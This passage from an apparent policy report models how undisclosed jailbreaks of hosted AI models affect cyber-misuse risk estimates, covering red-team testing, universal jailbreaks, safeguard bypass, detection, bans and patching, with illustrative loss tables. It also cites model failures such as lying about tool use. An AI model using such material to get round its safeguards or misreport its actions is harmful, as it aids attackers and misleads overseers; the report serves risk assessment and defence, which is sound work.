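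Reports also arrive late. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of software fixes. On November 3, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The statements may cover slightly different kinds of attack, but an analyst who relied on the official view in early November would have missed about two months of growth.

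After that, the published numbers rose quickly. McCarthy and Ramati linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms in October and counted another 20 related ones in the next three weeks. Some of the increase may come from companies looking harder and from vendors giving similar attacks a common name. Wiz also sells products that detect these attacks. But its response team received three times as many requests for help, which is harder to explain by relabeling. According to ThreatRoundup, the FBI's December warning gives no incident count, so it can't show how much of the growth is real.

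### When cheap alternatives are enough

There is a strong argument that secret jailbreaks add little to total harm today. If a criminal can get adequate help by telling a cheap model a simple lie, better safeguards on a leading hosted model will mostly send that criminal elsewhere. The FBI and NCSC evidence supports this for common kinds of hacking. The availability of easier options would also explain why secret jailbreaks rarely appear in the record, even if attackers are not hiding them.

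The loss that a secret method adds depends on how much better the attacker does with it than with the next best option. Suppose a criminal group can break into 10% of its targets with an open model and 12% with a hosted model that it jailbreaks using a secret method. If developers blocked every such method, the group would switch to the open model and its break-ins would fall by only a sixth. If the open model instead succeeded on 0.1% of targets and the hosted one on 5%, the same fix would prevent 98% of the break-ins. An analyst therefore needs to compare the models on the attacker's specific task, since an alternative that is good enough for stealing passwords may be useless for attacking a well-defended network.

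Secret methods therefore matter most for harms that only the strongest hosted models can help with. One example may be the attack GPT-6 Astra carried out on a simulated company network without its cyber safeguards. If open models can't do the same, a way to bypass Astra's safeguards gives an attacker help they can't get elsewhere. This advantage will shrink as open models improve, though each stronger hosted model may create a new one.

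Attackers' choices give mixed evidence on how large an advantage hosted models now have over open ones. State-linked groups used Claude and Gemini even though the developers could watch them, which suggests that those models offered something extra. But some of the groups may have been careless or thought they were unlikely to be caught. Demand for stolen API keys is also ambiguous evidence, because someone who pays nothing for a hosted model may use it even if an open one would be good enough.

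If skilled attackers are missing from the developer's published cases because they have moved to open models, an insurer covering misuse of the hosted model can reasonably expect few losses from them. If they are using the hosted model through methods the developer can't see, the insurer is already exposed. The published cases look the same either way. Evidence from victims and from seized or exposed attack servers could help show which explanation is right, if investigators recorded which model the attacker used and how it responded to harmful requests.

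### Why ordinary failures are easier to predict

Public data can predict some model failures well. In the OpenAI study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this with WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final answer for every conversation in a random sample of about 100,000. A judge model then checked the answers for 19 kinds of failure, from giving disallowed content to lying about tool use.

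Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model. The judge's WildChat rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 3.6 with access to the models' private reasoning and 4.0 without it, so outsiders would lose only a little accuracy overall. For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of about 11. That is fairly accurate given that the failure rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and especially given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

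In six categories of failure connected with agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages. The worst attacks in the table involved agents, so old chats would predict them poorly even if attackers' behaviour did not change.

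Attackers also choose their requests deliberately. Let *q(x)* be the share of ordinary conversations that resemble conversation *x*, and *f(x)* the chance that the model fails in it. The study estimates

sum over x of [ q(x) × f(x) ]

This predicts well if people keep using the model in roughly the same way, because *q* then changes slowly. An attacker, however, looks for an *x* with a high *f(x)*, even if it is rare in ordinary use. Suppose one secret wording always works but would occur by chance in only one in a billion ordinary conversations. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 0.01% chance of containing that wording, and the wording adds almost nothing to the average failure rate, but an attacker who knows it succeeds every time.

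Replaying old conversations also leaves out how attackers adapt to the model's answers. The researchers regenerated only the last answer, so an attacker had no chance to rephrase a request after a refusal.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often their WildChat answers contained any problem. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, including requests for help with misuse (rank correlation 0.97). The match may not mean that ordinary conversations can be used to judge resistance to attack, because, as they point out, common faults such as making things up or complying too readily may drive both rankings. Even if the order is right, an insurer can't tell from it how long a skilled attacker would need to break the top-ranked model.

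## How to allow for undisclosed methods in a risk estimate

An analyst who knows that some working jailbreaks are missing from the public record still has to produce a numerical risk estimate. They can take the public results at face value, assume the safeguards fail completely, add a safety margin, or put a probability distribution on how many attackers have access to undisclosed methods. The following example uses illustrative figures to show how much the resulting estimates can differ.

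Suppose 100 groups are capable of a serious cyberattack and willing to try one. Public methods give 2% of them access to what a hosted model can do without its safeguards. Access adds 2 percentage points to a group's yearly chance of success, and each success costs the victims $50 million. The misuse loss that the model adds is then

loss = N × A × U × D = 100 × 0.02 × 0.02 × $50 million = $2 million a year

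*N* is the number of groups, *A* is the share of groups with access, *U* is the uplift, and *D* is the damage per success. If undisclosed methods also reach a share *s* of the remaining 98 groups, *A* becomes 0.02 + 0.98*s*.

| Share of remaining groups with an undisclosed method | Average number of groups with access | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | $2 million |
| 5% | 6.9 | $6.9 million |
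| 20% | 21.6 | $21.6 million |
| 100% (full bypass) | 100 | $100 million |

### Taking public results at face value

An analyst who uses only public results estimates the risk at $2 million. Anyone can repeat the tests behind that figure, and it requires no guesses about what criminals know. This is the right method for comparing two models under the same attacks or checking that a fix works. It can even overstate the risk if the public results include attacks that have stopped working.

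As an estimate of total risk, it assumes that *s* is exactly zero, which is hard to defend. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.6 system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and the UK AI Security Institute found them in every round of testing. It's possible that none of the 98 groups has one, so *s* could still be close to zero, but an analyst who assumes this needs a reason.

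The 2% may also be wrong for some customers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, because safeguards can differ between platforms and levels of access. It also recommends standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. This information would help an analyst estimate *A* and *U* in the example.

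### Assuming that safeguards fail

The opposite approach is to assume that every group has full access, which produces the $100 million figure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made this assumption in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which presents nine risk models of AI-assisted attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by top state agencies. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. The team considered adding a factor for whether attackers can get past the safeguards, but left it out because even leading AI models were prone to jailbreaking. The paper dates from December 2025, before the stronger safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and the team expected the factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

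An analyst can calculate the full-bypass figure without knowing any secret methods. If a loss of $100 million a year would be acceptable, the analyst can stop there. If it wouldn't, the gap between $2 million and $100 million shows how much depends on the safeguards.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) argues for reporting both ends of that range. It recommends that developers test a model's dangerous abilities before adding safeguards, then test whether the safeguards work, including under attack. It also recommends giving government institutes access to the unprotected models.

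The article's small study of older models shows why one result isn't enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with fewer than 15%. An analyst who assumed total safeguard failure would have rated the two models about the same. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly. An analyst who looked only at compliance would have missed that a secret bypass was probably worth more on o1 than on Gemini. (The team had no access to the unprotected models, so the chemistry scores are a stand-in for their real abilities.)

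The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a similar comparison from developers who sign it. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They must also, with some exceptions, give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safety measures.

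The $100 million is an upper bound only if the other inputs are right. The true loss could be higher if testers failed to draw out everything the unprotected model can do, or if an easy bypass attracted groups that would otherwise not have tried. The figure is also flawed as a forecast because it doesn't account for safeguards. It is the same for a developer that has made jailbreaks very hard to find as for one that has done nothing, so it can't help a regulator or insurer reward better protection.

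### Safety margins and safety cases

A third option is to multiply the public estimate by a fixed factor. A factor of three would turn $2 million into $6 million. This is simple, and if a regulator sets the factor in advance, a developer can't adjust it to suit the result.

The EU code requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty: limits of the assessment, the possibility that attackers get around safeguards, and changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. Developers must describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. The public sees at most a summary, so an outside analyst may be unable to check how much of the margin covers undisclosed methods.

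A multiplier fails when the public result is zero, as it was for the 30 public methods tried on Fable 5. Adding groups works better. If the analyst assumes five more groups have access, the estimate rises from $2 million to $7 million, or from zero to $5 million if no public method works. But a fixed allowance of either kind doesn't change with the amount of testing the developer does, and there is no agreed way to choose it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling when experts don't agree on what that is.

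A safety case spreads the margin over many steps. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer argues that its tests don't understate the risk and that it will act before the risk crosses the limit. The claim about testing requires a red team that is on average more skilled than the novices it stands in for, earns large rewards for breaking the safeguards, and owns no shares in the company. Its members may also attempt the harmful requests in any order, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in a particular sequence.

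The developer in this safety case relies on the simulation in which all safeguards suddenly fail, rather than estimating how likely a secret universal jailbreak is. This is more informative than a multiplier because it reflects how quickly harm would build up, but it is less reassuring for undisclosed methods, which the developer may be slow to notice. Clymer and colleagues warn that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause serious harm. They call their uplift calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

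The UK AI Security Institute's more general *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are considering. They should then list the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The guidance suggests using outside experts to gather or review the evidence, but it doesn't prescribe an allowance for undisclosed methods.

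UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces the safety case, which the institute helped write, as a way to connect test results to a limit on risk. An analyst can also work backwards from such a limit. If the highest acceptable loss in the example is $10 million, no more than ten groups can have access. Public methods give two groups access, so the safeguards are adequate only if undisclosed methods give access to at most eight of the other 98. Experts may find it easier to judge whether eight is plausible than to choose a safety factor.

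### Putting a probability on undisclosed access

The fourth approach gives each possible value of *s* a weight. Suppose the analyst puts 50% on undisclosed methods reaching none of the remaining groups, 35% on their reaching 5%, and 15% on their reaching 20%. The expected loss is

0.50 × $2 million + 0.35 × $6.9 million + 0.15 × $21.6 million = $6.7 million

The other approaches are special cases of this one. Taking public results at face value puts all the weight on 0%, and assuming total failure puts it all on 100%. Multiplying the public estimate by three is equivalent to being certain that undisclosed methods reach about 4% of the remaining groups. An analyst who writes down a distribution has to defend it openly, which is a good reason to prefer this approach. Murray and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future versions of their models, with an extra factor for the probability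 that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

The analyst can also update the distribution with new test results. Suppose expert testers find a universal jailbreak within a day. The analyst thinks this was 10% likely if undisclosed methods had reached none of the groups, 40% likely if they had reached 5%, and 80% likely if they had reached 20%. By Bayes' rule, the weights on these three cases become 16%, 45% and 39%, and the expected loss rises from $6.7 million to $11.8 million. If the testers had found none in that day, the expected loss would have fallen to $4.3 million.

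The size of the change depends on how much the testers' success reveals about real attackers. Testers who can see the classifiers' decisions might succeed on almost any system. If the three chances were 70%, 80% and 90%, finding a jailbreak would raise the estimate only to $7.3 million.

The main objection is that the starting weights are largely guesses. Estimates of unseen methods and results from closed testing give some guidance, but neither shows how many groups hold a secret method, so the analyst has to rely partly on expert judgement. For one of their nine models, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, then asked again after the experts had discussed their differences. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For the other models, the team used language models to simulate experts. On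 the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI. Simulated experts would therefore be a risky source for the 15% weight in the example, which has to reflect how badly things could turn out.

Expert judgement is weaker still for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data, whereas the known rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. The same set of weights therefore deserves less trust when applied to biological risk.

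A single average can look precise while hiding all this, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can choose weights that produce it. Publishing the three separate losses and their weights makes this easier to spot. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact figures for decisions, but they argue that publishing numbers lets experts see where they disagree. That is also a reasonable argument for publishing the $6.7 million figure, provided nobody treats it as a measurement.

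### Whether the weights or the uplift matter more

The next table varies the weights and the uplift together. It multiplies or divides the uplift by four, an assumed factor chosen to show how sensitive the result is.

| Added yearly chance of success | Weights 70%, 25%, 5% | Weights 50%, 35%, 15% | Weights 30%, 40%, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $1.1 million | $1.7 million | $2.5 million |
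| 2 points | $4.2 million | $6.7 million | $9.8 million |
| 8 points | $16.8 million | $26.6 million | $39.4 million |

The loss is 2.3 times as large under the most pessimistic weights as under the most optimistic, and 16 times as large at the highest uplift as at the lowest. Much of that difference comes from the wide range chosen for the uplift, but the uplift also has a larger effect when both inputs change by the same proportion. Doubling the uplift doubles the loss, while doubling the average share of groups reached by undisclosed methods, from 4.75% to 9.5%, raises it by only 70%, because the two groups with public access contribute the same amount either way.

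The weights could still matter more if the uplift were well known. With the uplift fixed at 2 points, the estimate ranges from $2 million to $21.6 million across the three access scenarios. If good experiments had narrowed the uplift to between 1.5 and 2.5 points, an analyst with no idea which scenario is right would improve the estimate more by learning about undisclosed access than by running another uplift study.

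Murray and colleagues found that none of the four factors in their risk models was enough on its own to explain the uncertainty in total risk. In two of their nine scenarios, including espionage by the most skilled attackers, the expected loss was lower with the AI of the time than without it. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts' overly narrow ranges and partly to those experts' view that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. The estimates are for 2025 models and are probably out of date, but they suggest that the groups most likely to hold a secret method may not gain the most from using it.

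### When many groups share one method

The expected loss depends only on the average number of groups with access, but the chance of a disastrous year also depends on whether they get access separately or together. If each group has to find its own jailbreak, a few will probably succeed in any year. If one universal jailbreak is circulating privately, dozens of groups could get access in the same week.

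The table compares three cases with the same average. In the first, each of the 98 groups has an independent 4.75% chance of holding an undisclosed method. The second uses the weights of 50%, 35% and 15%. In the third, there is a 4.75% chance that one shared method reaches all 98 groups, and otherwise none has access.

| How groups get undisclosed access | Expected loss | Chance of at least one success | Chance of three or more successes |
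|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | $6.7 million | 12.5% | 0.03% |
| Three weighted scenarios | $6.7 million | 11.8% | 0.15% |
| One shared method | $6.7 million | 7.9% | 1.5% |

A year with losses of at least $150 million is about 50 times as likely with one shared method as with separate ones. A year with no losses is also more likely with a shared method, so a few such years could easily reassure an insurer that is exposed to one. An insurer whose policy pays only for losses above $100 million would need to know which case applies, and it couldn't work that out from the expected loss.

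Simple models tend to leave out this kind of dependence. Clymer and colleagues assume in their basic calculation that each misuse attempt is independent, although their test of sudden safeguard failure partly makes up for this. Bayesian networks, one of several approaches that Jackson and colleagues review, can represent the dependence. They are diagrams in which arrows show how each variable affects the chances of the next. In the example, one variable would be whether a universal method is circulating, with an arrow to each group's chance of access. If testers found such a method in use, the estimated chance of access would rise for all the groups at once. However, large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

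Murray and colleagues already represent their models as Bayesian networks. But they asked experts how uncertain they were about the average yearly harm, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to allow for rare extreme events when answering this. The paper suggests modelling those events separately and notes that decision-makers may prefer the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. For undisclosed methods, an estimate should give both that chance and the average yearly harm.

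### Detection, bans and fixes

The losses in the table apply if groups keep their access all year. On a hosted model, they may lose it when the developer notices the method and fixes the weakness. Suppose an undisclosed method reaches 20% of the remaining groups, and the developer takes two months to notice it and another month to fix it. If a group's chance of success is proportional to how long it has access, 19.6 groups with three months each are equivalent to 4.9 groups with a full year. The expected loss is then $6.9 million instead of $21.6 million.

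Faster fixes help little if detection is slow. If the method goes undetected for ten months, halving the repair time from a month to two weeks shortens access by only about 5%. Assuming that risk is proportional to the length of access can also overstate or understate the benefit of shortening it. An attacker who needs only a day of help gains almost as much from brief access as from long access. A project that needs four months of continuous help may fail completely if access ends after three.

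A developer's speed of response matters most when groups share a method. In the third row of the previous table, ending access after three months would roughly halve the expected loss, from $6.7 million to $3.2 million. It would also cut the chance of three or more successes by around 95%, from 1.5% to about 0.08%. Looking only at expected loss would therefore greatly undervalue a developer's ability to respond quickly.

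A ban affects only one account, and a determined group will open or steal another. If each ban locks a group out for ten days and it gets banned three times a year, it loses about 8% of its access time. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this delay separately. The developer tells its main red team when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, but lets them keep working so they have more time to look for jailbreaks. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

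Clymer and colleagues also propose a way to measure patching when jailbreaks are rare. When testers find a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions of it and gives them to different members of the red team. Each jailbreak found then provides several measurements of how much an attacker could do before the patch takes effect.

### Counting each uncertainty once

An analyst who combines these approaches can easily allow for the same uncertainty twice. Tripling the $6.7 million as a safety margin gives about $20 million, roughly the same estimate as assuming with certainty that undisclosed methods reach a fifth of the remaining groups. The weights already allow for attackers getting round the safeguards, so an extra margin should cover only the other uncertainties named in the EU code, such as improvements in the model or tests that missed some of its abilities.

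The effects of cautious assumptions also multiply. If four people each double one input to be safe, the estimate rises 16-fold to $106 million, more than the original figure for complete safeguard failure. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. It is better to use a best estimate for each input and make the allowance for undisclosed methods once, where readers can see it.

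Double counting can also make the estimate too low. Suppose an experiment measures uplift with the safeguards switched on and finds 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying this by the share of groups with access gives a loss of about $330,000, but this counts the safeguards twice, once for weakening the model's answers and again for keeping groups out. The uplift in the formula has to be measured on the unprotected model or on one that testers have jailbroken. The estimates by Murray and colleagues already assume access, so an analyst can multiply them by a probability of access without double counting.

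An analyst can make the same error with the number of groups. Most groups that developers have caught misusing the model already had some form of access, so an analyst who counts only those groups and then multiplies by 2% would wrongly remove nearly all of them. If the uplift already measures the advantage over freely available open-weight models, the analyst shouldn't also subtract groups that might switch to those models. And if experts gave *s* as an average over the year, they have already allowed for fixes, so the analyst shouldn't shorten the access time again.

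### What an estimate should state

Readers can judge the allowance only if they know what testing it is meant to supplement. The table shows what a published estimate for the example might contain, again with invented entries.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Attacks tried | 30 public methods, one automated search, one expert team |
| Effort | 400 expert hours and 50,000 GPU-hours |
| Testers' access | Experts saw the classifiers' decisions and faced no bans |
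| Date and version | Launch version, tested over ten days in November |
| Unfixed findings | One universal jailbreak for cyber requests, known to the developer and one tester |
| Allowance | 0%, 5% or 20% of remaining groups, weighted 50%, 35% and 15% |
| Revision | After any of the listed events, and at least every six months |

None of these entries reveals how an attack works. The effort should include failed searches, because finding one jailbreak in 400 hours suggests a different risk from finding one in four hours. Unfixed findings should be listed separately from the allowance, since the developer knows about them and can estimate how many people could use them.

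OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 covers much of this list. It describes the testers' access in detail and gives the computing time for the automated search and the date the private firms' tests began. It also states that OpenAI fixed all the problems those firms found before launch. But its section on safeguards gives no numerical allowance for undisclosed methods and doesn't say what kind of finding would lead OpenAI to restrict the model. OpenAI's unpublished internal report may contain both.

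The EU code requires developers to report some of the missing information, though mainly to the regulator. A developer's report must describe the access and resources that testers had and list foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Under the code, if independent evaluators test the model after release and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Longer delays are allowed in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk, and a developer could probably argue this for many unfixed jailbreaks.

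The European Commission's chapter also lists events that should prompt a new report, including a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, a change in the model's abilities or tools, and new evidence that the earlier tests were misleading. Even without such an event, a developer's most capable models need an update every six months, unless they haven't changed or a better model is about to replace them.

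To allow for undisclosed methods, an analyst should also revise the risk estimate when specific events occur. The estimate should go up if two unconnected people report the same unfixed jailbreak, a working bypass appears for sale, logs show someone using an unfamiliar method, or an old attack works again after a fix. It should go down if skilled testers repeatedly fail to find a new attack, or if an open-weight model catches up with the hosted model, because the hosted model then provides less uplift.

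Some of these events are too urgent to leave for a six-month update. In the example, if a universal jailbreak became public and all 98 remaining groups started using it, the expected loss would rise by about $8 million for every month it went unfixed, which is more than the analyst had expected for the whole year.
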